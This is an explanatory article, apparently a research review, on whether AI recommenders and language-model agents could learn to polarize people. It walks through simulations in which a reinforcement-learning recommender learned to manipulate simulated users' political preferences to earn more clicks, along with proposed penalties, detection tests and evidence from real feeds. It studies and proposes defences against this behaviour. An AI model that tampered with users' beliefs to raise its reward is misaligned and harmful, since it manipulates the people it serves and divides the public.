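# AI agents that promote polarization rather than any particular belief

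## What it means to aim at polarization instead of a belief

Political persuaders, such as parties, advertisers and governments, usually try to win people over to a particular view. But some persuaders benefit from a divided public, whichever side prevails. AI researchers have raised the possibility that an AI system could become this kind of persuader without anyone intending it. A system rewarded for holding people's attention, or one that persuades people in pursuit of some other goal, might do better with a divided audience than with one that shares any particular belief.

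Human operators of fake accounts already work in both ways. OpenAI has banned two groups of ChatGPT users, probably based in China, who wrote about American tariffs. The group in OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) used comments and cartoons to attack the tariffs and American technology policy. The group in OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) posted both for and against the tariffs.

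The one-sided group stood to gain if it turned enough readers against the tariffs, because pressure to lift them might then grow. The two-sided group couldn't expect this, since each reader it won for the tariffs would offset one it won against them. It could still gain from the quarrel itself, which might draw more attention to its accounts or make it harder for a rival country to agree on anything. OpenAI judged that the operators were probably exploiting existing divisions rather than promoting an ideology. It inferred this from the pattern of posts, which also fits other motives, such as gathering followers in both camps for later use.

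Both groups ran what researchers call influence operations. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) defines these as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions, whether or not the message is true and whoever spreads it. *Paths to Influence* (2023) includes both promoting a narrative and sowing division among the possible aims. *This One Simple Trick Disrupts Digital Communities* (2018), a simulation study, gives an early description of the divisive aim and calls the practice "adversarial herding". The herders try to push the group apart by amplifying whatever positions people already hold, without steering the group toward any particular one.

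### Opinions, connections and feelings

Directional influence is influence meant to move people toward one particular belief, party or policy. Polarization is how far opinions in a group spread apart. Either can occur without the other. To illustrate this, suppose four people's opinions of a tariff are scored from 0 (wholly against) to 1 (wholly for). *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis, 2017) measures polarization by squaring each person's distance from the group's average opinion and adding up the results.

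| | Four opinions | Average | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Two move up and two move down by 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

A successful pro-tariff campaign shifts the average opinion without changing polarization. A successful campaign of division moves each person just as far, but it multiplies polarization by nine and the average stays the same.

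The measure is crude. Because it is a sum, it grows with the size of the group, so it can only compare groups of equal size. It also doesn't distinguish two hostile camps from a group with a large middle and a few outliers. Opinions of 0.08, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.92 score about 0.35, nearly the same as the bottom row, though half of those people are in the centre. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, use "polarization" in a sense closer to the everyday one, a separation into opposing camps with little middle ground. Still, most of the formal models use the sum of squares, and it captures the contrast with directional influence.

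Disagreement in those models means only how far the opinions of directly connected people differ, summed over all connections, so it depends on who talks to whom. If each of the four people in the bottom row is friends only with the person who shares their view, disagreement is zero. If each is instead friends only with an opponent, every friendship contributes 0.36 to disagreement. Their opinions, and so their polarization, are the same in both arrangements, at least until the friends start to influence one another. A platform that shields its users from opposing views can therefore have very little disagreement and high polarization, and Musco and colleagues suspect that the pursuit of revenue leads recommendation systems in that direction.

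People can also dislike the other side without being far from it on policy. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the opposing political side or, as Tyler and Iyengar put it, partisans' tendency to see their opponents as a stigmatized "out group". Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate a party from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning neither warm nor cold. A low rating indicates coolness, but not necessarily hatred. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that the average rating Americans gave the opposite party in interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. Part of the drop since 1978 may come from a change of wording, because interviewers then asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans" and now ask about the parties, which tend to get colder ratings than their supporters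 do.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 American partisans talk for ten minutes with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. Participants' ratings of that party rose by 4.3 points, which the researchers equate with undoing eight years of growing animosity. A chatbot can therefore change how partisans rate the other party, though in this experiment it reduced animosity.

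In the mathematical model of *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025), a wider spread of opinion around the line between left and right always raises average animosity, but animosity can also rise for other reasons. Under some conditions in the model, making divisive issues more salient raises both the spread of opinion and animosity. If that holds outside the model, an AI system could divide people just by choosing which topics they see, without changing anyone's mind about any single topic. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (Mahir, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds perceived polarization, people's tendency to think their society is more divided than it is. Noisy fake accounts could plausibly raise perceived polarization even if they persuaded no one.

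### Systems that pursue a reward

Reward is the number that training pushes a learning system to maximise. Engineers decide what the number measures, and training makes the behaviour that earns more of it more frequent. Engineers don't have to specify that behaviour, which makes the method both useful and worrying.

Engagement means measurable reactions to content, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Platforms can count it easily and it tends to rise with advertising income, so it is often the reward, or a large part of it.

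A recommender chooses and orders the content each user sees. It doesn't write any of it, so any influence it has comes from selecting what the same person sees many times a day.

A language-model agent is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) set up to act over many steps. One that runs a social media account might read the replies to its last post, decide what to write next, publish it and repeat. Such an agent may get no numerical reward while it runs, only a goal in its instructions, such as gaining followers. The question about division then applies to that goal in the same way.

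### Four ways to be involved

Suppose polarization rises among people whom an AI system reaches. There are four quite different things that could be going on.

Someone may have told the system to divide people, which we call instructed division. The Uncle Spam operators asked the model for comments on both sides and it supplied them, so any strategy was the operators'.

Or the system may have learned to divide people as an instrumental strategy, because a divided audience brings in more reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) gives the standard example, a recommender rewarded for clicks. Emotional users may be easier to predict, and the recommender can get more clicks from users it can predict. So it might show them polarizing posts now to make them more predictable later, even though its designers do not want it to get clicks that way.

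Division can also be a by-product of pursuing the reward, one that doesn't help to obtain it. Commercial publishers have long seemed to work this way. Axios' *How 'fake news' profits off both sides* (2017) reported on a Florida company that owned both conservative and liberal websites and ran nearly identical material on them with opposite spin. AI has made the business cheaper. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, traced 340 Facebook pages that reused one fabricated story template for politicians of opposing parties to earn advertising money. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, describes a YouTube presenter, "Felmon", who attacked Donald Trump until fewer of his videos were becoming popular, then reappeared weeks later on a pro-Trump channel attacking Democrats. People who work like this publish whatever gets clicks. They profit from a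 divided audience, but nothing in these reports shows that they choose their stories to divide it further.

The line can be hard to draw even in a laboratory. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), researchers had some language-model agents persuade others, and the targets came to rate opponents of their cause less favourably relative to its supporters, even when nobody had prescribed a tactic. This looks like a by-product of ordinary persuasion. But if the growing animosity also made the targets easier to persuade, the same result would be a candidate for an instrumental strategy, and a rise in animosity alone doesn't settle which it was. (The targets were also AI agents, so the result says little about people.)

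Finally, division may come from how people interact, which is called emergent division. No system aims at it, and no single system's reward explains it. People befriend those who agree with them, drop those who don't, and click on what confirms their views, so Wang and colleagues treat polarization as an outcome of the whole network. A recommender may speed this up, and AI agents may take part as users, but people would keep sorting themselves, perhaps more slowly, if any one of these systems were removed.

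Real cases can mix these. For example, an operator might instruct an agent to post on both sides of a dispute, and the agent might learn on its own that insults spread further.

### What would show an instrumental strategy

Instructed division leaves evidence because somebody has to give the instruction. OpenAI, for example, could read the requests that the Uncle Spam operators typed. Division that is emergent or a by-product may do as much damage, but it involves no strategy for an investigator to uncover. Instrumental division is the hardest to detect, because there is no instruction to find and the posts may look just like those of a system for which division is a by-product. A check for political bias can also find nothing, since a perfectly successful campaign of division leaves the average opinion unchanged.

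The fix depends on whether division is a by-product or a means of earning reward. If it is a by-product, engineers may be able to find calmer content that earns as much reward. If it is a means, calmer content earns less, and further training would probably bring the division back in some other form.

To show that a system promotes division as an instrumental strategy, an investigator needs evidence that division raises the system's reward, that the system's behaviour depends on this, and that real audiences respond as the argument assumes. Any one of these can be true without the others.

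Everitt and colleagues draw a causal diagram of a system and look for a path from its decisions through some variable to its reward. In a click-driven recommender, the path runs from posts to users' opinions to clicks. They call this an instrumental control incentive. If the posts changed opinions but opinions didn't affect clicks, the change would be a side effect and there would be no such incentive. The engineers could remove the incentive by rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, since changing the user would then not increase the recommender's reward.

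A path in a diagram shows only that influencing opinions could increase the system's reward. It doesn't show by how much, or which way opinions would have to move, and it is consistent with a contented moderate being as predictable as an angry partisan. The reward from a divided audience therefore has to be measured against the reward from an undivided one. Measuring whether divisive posts get more clicks isn't enough, because a furious post may get clicks today without changing anyone. In that case, dividing the audience has added no reward. The time span over which the system adds up its reward also matters. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, changing a user takes many steps, and a system that counted only the next click would have little to gain from what the user thinks next month.

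A system may also fail to act on an incentive. Carroll and colleagues note that it may have had too little data or training, lacked the capacity, or settled on a different strategy that worked well enough. To learn whether a system acts on an incentive, researchers have to change the circumstances and watch what it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for this, illustrated by a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be wrecked anyway, but not if the insurer were certain to pay anyway, which shows that the money was his reason and the car's destruction was a side effect.

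They apply the same reasoning to a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far end of each level. When experimenters put the coin in front of the program, it still carried on to the end of the level. Its behaviour had not depended on getting the coin, though anyone watching it in training would have thought it did.

For polarization, the corresponding experiment would make the audience end up equally divided whatever the system posted. A system that had favoured divisive posts in order to divide the audience would lose its reason to favour them, while one that favoured them for their immediate clicks would carry on. The test works only if the system adapts to new circumstances. A recommender whose settings no longer change would post the same things in either case, so the experimenters would have to retrain it under the new conditions.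 They can do that in a simulation, but on a live platform nobody can fix in advance how divided the users will become.

Simulated users respond to divisive content as their programmers specified, so if the programmers were wrong about people, a strategy that succeeds in simulation may fail outside it. Real readers mostly ignored the Uncle Spam posts. The Facebook pages that Lavigne and colleagues traced drew more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares, but this engagement doesn't show whether people's opinions changed. Where researchers have measured AI's effect on partisan feeling directly, it has not lasted long. In a follow-up with about 1,100 Democrats, Lira Luttges and colleagues found that most of the warmth their chatbot produced had faded within a week. A system that set people against each other through similar conversations might have to keep repeating them, unless resentment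 lasts longer than goodwill, which the experiment did not test.

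## A simulated recommender that learned to polarize its users

Much of the research on whether recommenders divide people starts from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book on keeping AI under human control, he considers a system rewarded for clicks. Such a system can show people what they already like to click on, but Russell thinks it gets more clicks by changing people so that they become more predictable, because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. He says that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

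In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did. The reader argued that changing people is hard, so any gain in predictability would probably be too small to distinguish from noise, and that showing people what they want today would earn more. Another person replied that Facebook had experimented with using reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from reward, to decide which notifications to send. Such a system has at least a theoretical incentive to change its users. The replier conceded that a method that didn't plan ahead might have done just as well.

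Russell's argument also has a gap. Someone who predictably ignores everything earns the system nothing, so predictability only pays if it brings more clicks.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a simulation in which recommenders could change their users. A recommender can do this by changing people's interests or by changing who stays on the platform. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Its recommender will then seem to have improved, even though nobody has changed their mind.

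Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users "hidden" when a system learns only from the current click, and they showed that engineers can accidentally reveal it. They trained 20 news recommenders, each learning only from immediate results. Every ten steps, an outer procedure replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. Recommenders that had made their users easier to predict tended to score well, so they were more likely to be copied. With copying, users' interests drifted faster and further than without it, even though the measure of success was the same.

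The drift was there "by construction" because the programmers had made users more interested in whatever they saw. The copying increased this existing drift, but only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The platform usually ended up with a single type of user, so its audience was closer to uniform than polarized.

### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked at political division directly. They first circulated the work in 2021. Their recommender plans ahead by design, because they treat recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices with consequences. At each step the system observes a state (here, a record of what it has shown and what the user clicked), chooses an item, collects a reward and moves to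 a new state. It tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. If γ is close to 1, a click far in the future is worth nearly as much as one now.

A record of clicks doesn't show why users clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The causal diagram therefore needs a variable for the user's hidden preferences. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to those preferences, because what people read can change what they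 want to read.

With that arrow in place, a recommendation can lead to reward in two ways:

- recommendation → click → reward
- recommendation → changed preferences → later click → later reward

The designers want the system to use the upper path. The lower path gives it what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the user's preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of the lower path "user tampering" and define it in two stages. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden preferences and doing so would raise its expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. Tampering can therefore be learnable without any system exploiting it. Neither definition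 mentions polarization, so a recommender that made people more moderate because moderates clicked more would also be tampering with them.

They distinguish this from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is calculated. In their recommender, a click earns one point both before and after the tampering, but the user's click rate changes. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity being tampered with doesn't affect what the system observes next. A recommender can't meet that condition, because it learns about its users from their clicks.

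### Thirty recommendations, five users

In the experiment, the system made 30 recommendations in a row to one simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Five users took part, and these were their starting chances of clicking on an article from each source:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
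| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Only one thing could change these numbers. Whenever the system showed a right-wing user a left-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on right-wing articles was updated:

new chance = min(*p* × old chance, 1.0)

The multiplier *p* is random, with an average above 1. The same rule applies in reverse to left-wing users. The appendix, which states the rule, gives the ceiling as 1.0, but the description of the experiment sets it at 0.75 because the researchers thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on every article from their own side. In this simulation, being polarized means only having more interest in articles from one's own side. The rule doesn't change users' interest in the other side's articles, and the users never interact with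 each other.

The system's input did not identify the user. It consisted of six counts, the number of articles shown and the number clicked from each of three sources. The system received one point per click, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, so a click on the last recommendation was worth about 97% as much as a click on the first.

The recommender used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each step, the estimate moves towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the best estimate in the next state s′. Credit for a successful late recommendation gradually passes back to the earlier ones that made it possible. Industrial systems use neural networks for this, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler form because it has been proven to converge on the best strategy. A neural network might have settled on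 a harmless strategy even though tampering earned more.

They then ran the trained system for 10,000 episodes with each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of an episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks indicated the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users clicked on only one in ten of them. It returned to left-wing articles in the second half, and the users now clicked on them more often. With right-wing users, it did the reverse. The system had no overall political lean, but it moved each group further in the direction that group already leaned.

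The system showed the centrist mostly centrist articles. The updating rule never applied to this user, who counted as neither left-wing nor right-wing, so the system did not benefit from showing unpopular articles. This is the experiment's best evidence that the system showed partisans opposing articles because of their effect.

The system also used the same three-phase strategy on four users it had not been trained on. Two were more extreme than any of the original five, with a 0.5 chance of clicking on their own side's articles and a 0.05 chance of clicking on anything else. The other two were partisans who rarely clicked on centrist articles.

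### How far ahead it pays to look

The early loss and the later gain can be illustrated with a simplified sum. Suppose the system already knows that it has the strong left user, and that eight right-wing articles are enough to raise this user's click rate from 0.4 to 0.75. The eight articles bring in 0.8 clicks on average. The other 22 recommendations then bring in 16.5, for a total of 17.3, while a system that showed only left-wing articles from the start would get 12. Shorter sequences give a different answer:

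| Recommendations in total | Left-wing articles only | Eight right-wing articles first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 clicks | 2.3 clicks |
| 15 | 6.0 clicks | 6.05 clicks |
| 30 | 12.0 clicks | 17.3 clicks |

The strategy breaks even at about 15 recommendations. Discounting future clicks more steeply has a similar effect to ending the sequence sooner. With γ at 0.9 instead of 0.999, showing the eight right-wing articles is no longer worthwhile even over 30 recommendations (about 3.5 discounted clicks against 3.8 without them).

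How strongly users react matters just as much. To get from 0.4 to 0.75 in eight steps, each opposing article has to raise the click rate by about 8%. If an opposing article raised it by less than about 2.6%, showing this user even one would reduce total clicks over 30 recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans specify only that the average multiplier is above 1, so readers can't tell how far above that threshold their users were.

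A long planning horizon doesn't have to lead to tampering, though. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which people's tastes are fixed and they leave once they dislike an item. Nearly everyone likes one category of content about 80% of the time. Half the users like another category 95% of the time, and the other half like it only 10% of the time. A short-sighted system always recommends the widely liked category, and users like about 4 items on average before leaving. A system that looks ahead always recommends the divisive category. It quickly loses half its users, but the rest stay so long that the average rises to 9.55. This more than doubles the system's reward and changes who is in its audience, without changing anyone's preferences.

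### What the programmers put in

Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to become more polarized when shown opposing articles, which is the obvious objection to the experiment. They agree that the users are greatly simplified, but say they wanted to test whether a system would exploit such a reaction if it existed. They based the reaction on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. This is a fair defence of a limited claim, because an ordinary learning method found the three-phase strategy from clicks alone, without anyone programming it.

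*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* instead models users who drift towards whatever the system recommends. If that is how people react, showing left-wing articles to a left-wing user gets clicks now and also makes the user more left-wing, so the system never has to give up clicks to polarize anyone. A system with no foresight would choose the same articles. Polarization could then be a by-product of seeking immediate clicks, and it would be very hard to tell from the feed whether the system was polarizing users as a strategy. The strategy was easy to see in the experiment because the users reacted against opposing articles, so the system had to give up clicks at first to polarize them.

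The system also earned little extra reward by polarizing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a crude baseline that recommended at random for the first third of each episode and then stuck with whichever source had done best so far, and it earned a similar reward. They find this more worrying, because the system learned to tamper with users even though harmless alternatives were nearly as good, and it did so consistently when they retrained it.

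But Q-learning converges on the best strategy even if its advantage is tiny, so consistent results across retraining show only that tampering was better, not by how much. A less thorough learner facing noisy data from real people could easily miss such a small advantage. If the reward is similar, a company could also give up tampering without losing much reward. However, the baseline is an imperfect comparison, because about three of its ten random recommendations would have come from the opposing side, which would have polarized its users a little too.

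Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their environment is highly abstract compared with an industrial recommender, and that we can learn more from it about whether tampering can occur than about how it would look in practice. They suggest repeating the experiment with neural networks, longer sequences, more sources and users whose opinions also change because of outside influences.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, used the simulation differently, deliberately rewarding one agent for polarizing its users and another for depolarizing them, so the division was instructed. Sparr presents the work as a warning about future uses, not as proof that anything of the kind is happening.

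### Penalties and blind spots

One possible remedy is to penalize recommenders for changing people's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that engineers train a model on past clicks to predict, before release, how a new recommender would change its users. They tested the idea on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. Users chose less randomly at certain points, so a recommender could score higher with them there. A system that planned ahead drove users away from their original tastes and gathered them around one point on the circle, and a short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree. As in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, making users more predictable brought them together instead of splitting them into camps.

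The penalty works by scoring each chosen item three times: by the engagement it gets from the user as they are now, by the engagement it would have got from the user as they were at the start, and by the engagement it would have got if the user's tastes had developed "naturally". For natural development, Carroll and colleagues use the way tastes would change under random recommendations. A system that turned people into something else would do badly on the two added scores. The results, for users whose reactions were fully known, were as follows:

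| System | Engagement | Sum of all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the penalty reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%. The penalised system got less engagement than the short-sighted system did without a penalty, so a company interested only in engagement would have little reason to adopt it. The penalised and unpenalised planning systems ranked in the same order when the researchers replaced full knowledge of the users with a model learned from clicks. The researchers note that they set up the simulation so that a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

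Their idea of natural development would work poorly for the polarizing users described above. A random feed shows a left-wing user about ten right-wing articles in 30, more than the eight needed in the illustrative sum. So "natural" development would also polarize people, though more slowly, and the corresponding part of the penalty would have little effect by the end. The comparison with the user's original tastes would still work, but it would also penalize the system when people changed their minds for good reasons.

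*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive instead of outweighing it. Engineers mark part of the world, such as political beliefs, as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. The system then gets credit only for the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. In the paper's example, an agent is fetching ice cream and a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The modified agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay put whatever it did, so it takes the long way round for 1 point. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

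They also tried this on the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. Users' preferences drifted less, and the recommender was about as accurate as before. But the drift didn't stop, because the simulated users became more interested in anything they saw, so even a random recommender changed their preferences. Farquhar and colleagues point out that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its ordinary behaviour is harmless. If the articles people find most interesting also radicalise them, a system with no incentive to change their beliefs will still radicalise them as a by-product. The method also depends on estimating what people would have believed under different recommendations, which experiments can't establish beyond a single step without further assumptions.

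Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a practical objection to a related idea from Everitt and colleagues, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original preferences. Someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations based on outdated preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several systems so that the one pursuing user engagement doesn't plan ahead, while those serving other interests, such as those of content creators, can. That would help, but Krueger and colleagues showed that a short-sighted learner can still acquire long-term incentives from the procedure that selects it.

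Users can also look ahead. In the mathematical model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), people sometimes linger on tempting content that they don't value, and the algorithm responds by showing them more. They can change this by refusing such content, but each refusal requires a sacrifice now, so only users who care enough about later recommendations find it worthwhile. The algorithm steers the others towards whatever holds their attention longest. Adding a small, mildly inconvenient way to signal disapproval, such as an extra click, greatly reduces the foresight that users need. Shirali assumes that people's interests stay fixed during a session, so the result applies to users' control over the feed, not to whether they could protect their opinions from it.

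### How far ahead deployed recommenders look

If tampering needs a long horizon, it matters how far ahead real recommenders count their reward. Many still count only immediate reactions. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, reports that the use of reinforcement learning in web-scale recommenders "remains scarce", because there are hundreds of millions of items to choose from and rebuilding existing systems is costly and risky.

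Their own system looks ahead to the end of a session, which runs from a user's arrival to their departure. It is trained on a simulator built from the company's existing click predictor before it meets real people. In a live test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%, so looking ahead within a session helps. A session could in principle include 30 recommendations, so this horizon doesn't rule out the simulated recommender's strategy, but people's politics would have to change within minutes. The training simulator would also have to capture that change, or the system could not learn to cause it.

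*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also uses sessions. It reports that a recommender trained on the total reward of a session did better than conventional ones, though this comparison relied on a model of users' feedback. Reinforcement learning has also reached very large platforms. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on 5% of traffic in the main feeds of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with 400 million daily users, where reinforcement learning helped match recommendations to users' preferences. A system can use reinforcement learning for that without planning weeks ahead, so we can infer little about the incentive from the use of the method alone.

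Some companies look much further ahead. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify predicts the number of days out of the next 60 that a listener will return to an item, and uses this to choose recommendations. The engineers hypothesize that good recommendations create listening habits. Spotify is openly rewarding a lasting change in its users, and most listeners would presumably be glad to find a podcast they keep returning to. On a political feed, 60 days would be long enough for a recommender to earn more reward by changing users' opinions.

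Long-term use is hard to reward directly, so engineers often reward a substitute they can measure sooner. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), Pinterest's engineers credit a recommendation with some of what the user does afterwards, including moving from one pin to the next in what they call a "rabbit hole". In long-running tests, this increased both engagement and the number of users who stayed. The lower path in the causal diagram requires this kind of credit for later behavior.

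Long-term reward doesn't always favour a narrower feed. In *ConAlign* (2026), engineers at Kuaishou tested a new recommender on 10% of traffic. Each user's viewing was spread over a wider range of content, and users were more likely to stay. A wide range of topics can still include one-sided politics, though. The number of daily users rose by only 0.069%, and the engineers describe such figures as notoriously hard to improve. This lends some support to the forum reader who thought the benefit of changing people would be too small to distinguish from noise.

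Companies also choose between versions of a recommender by comparing them on live users, often for a week or more. Even if each version optimizes only for immediate results, this selection covers a longer period and could favour a version that happens to change its users in profitable ways, much like the copying in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues. The selection pressure is probably far weaker than in the simulation, which compared 20 recommenders every ten steps. In the team's simpler tests, the hidden incentive appeared less often when there were fewer learners or more time between comparisons.

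## What experiments on real social media feeds found

Other researchers have looked for effects of ranking on real people by studying a change Facebook made in January 2018. Facebook had relied more on signs of passive interest, such as clicks, to rank posts, and it now gave much more weight to shares and reactions. Facebook's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, said the goal was to help people have "more meaningful social interaction", and the change became known as the Meaningful Social Interactions update. Internal documents that became public in 2021 show that Facebook also predicted whether a user would reshare a post and how much the user's friends would then react, and promoted posts that scored well on these predictions.

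In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) built a mathematical model of what such a change does. People in the model want to know a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their views form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the available news items. From a headline, they can tell only which side an item is on. Most people prefer to click on their own side, and everyone clicks more on items near the top of the ranking. After reading an item, some people "highlight" it (like or share it), but only if it is close to their own view.

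The important assumption is that people with extreme views highlight more. In the simplest version, someone whose view is *z* standard deviations from the centre is the kind of person who highlights with probability

1 − e^(−z²/2)

This is zero at the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely scores vary. In a bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the average.)

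The platform ranks items by popularity. A click adds 1 to an item's score, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, so η is the extra weight on likes and shares. Once many people have used the platform, the clicks on items with position *y* are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and μ(y) is how many highlights they attract. If η is zero, people mostly click on what is common, which is moderate and close to the truth. If η is large, the items that extreme users highlight rise to the top, and other people click on them because they are at the top. Germano and colleagues measure polarization by the gap between what the two sides read. When they raised η from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the gap grew from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement grows with η as well, so a platform that cares only about engagement would choose a high value.

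They also tried a version in which moderates highlighted as often as everyone else, which they think is closer to how people share restaurant reviews or entertainment. Raising η again increased engagement, but the gap shrank from 1.8 to 1.3. In the model, the platform therefore gains from rewarding likes and shares whether this divides its users or brings them together, and which of these happens depends on who likes and shares.

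It could hardly be anything else, because the model leaves out how people's opinions change. If reading extreme items made people more extreme, they would probably highlight more, and the platform would then have an incentive for user tampering.

### Surveys before and after the change

Germano and colleagues used surveys from Italy and the United States to test whether people became more polarized after the update. The Italian survey covered 26,558 people between June 2017 and June 2018. It had no questions about Facebook, so they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. After the update, these internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to the others, to place themselves outside the political centre, centre-left and centre-right. Before the update, 36% of respondents had done so. The difference appeared only from the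 third month.

Affective polarization, which the researchers could measure for 14,837 of the Italians, also rose among internet users relative to the others. The article's text gives the rise as around 0.9 SD, but its estimates (0.067 on a measure with an SD of 0.57) imply about 0.12 SD, a small effect.

For the United States, the study combined six surveys with 11,234 respondents, taken between January 2016 and July 2019. After the update, Facebook users became about 7 percentage points more likely to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, relative to users of other social media. Before the update, 19% of all respondents described themselves that way. These surveys couldn't show whether people had come to dislike the other party more.

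These people weren't assigned to Facebook at random, so something else may have affected the two groups differently, such as Italy's general election in March 2018. The estimates grew when the researchers left out January to March, which is somewhat reassuring, although the months after an election aren't ordinary either. In the United States, Facebook users had been about 5 points less likely than comparable users of other platforms to hold very liberal or very conservative views, and most of the later rise only closed that gap.

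Germano and colleagues propose an "engagement tax", which the platform would pay on every like or share. With a tax of τ per highlight, the platform would choose η to maximise

engagement(η) − τ × highlights(η)

With the tax, a higher η costs the platform money, so it chooses a lower one. Regulators would only have to count likes and shares, without judging whether any post was false or divisive. But a uniform tax would also discourage people from sharing restaurant reviews, which in the model brings people together. The researchers therefore suggest higher rates for political or health content, though someone would then have to decide which posts count as political. They also warn that a platform might respond by personalizing its rankings more, which in the model raises engagement and increases the difference between what the two sides read.

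The tax would make divisive ranking less rewarding for an AI system, whether the system came to it by accident or as a strategy, as long as the reward came from likes and shares. It would not affect a system rewarded for viewing time.

### What engagement ranking shows people

Ranking can change which posts people see, how they feel about the other side and what they think about particular issues. A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others, and much of the disagreement about feeds comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

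The evidence is clearest on what feeds show people. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

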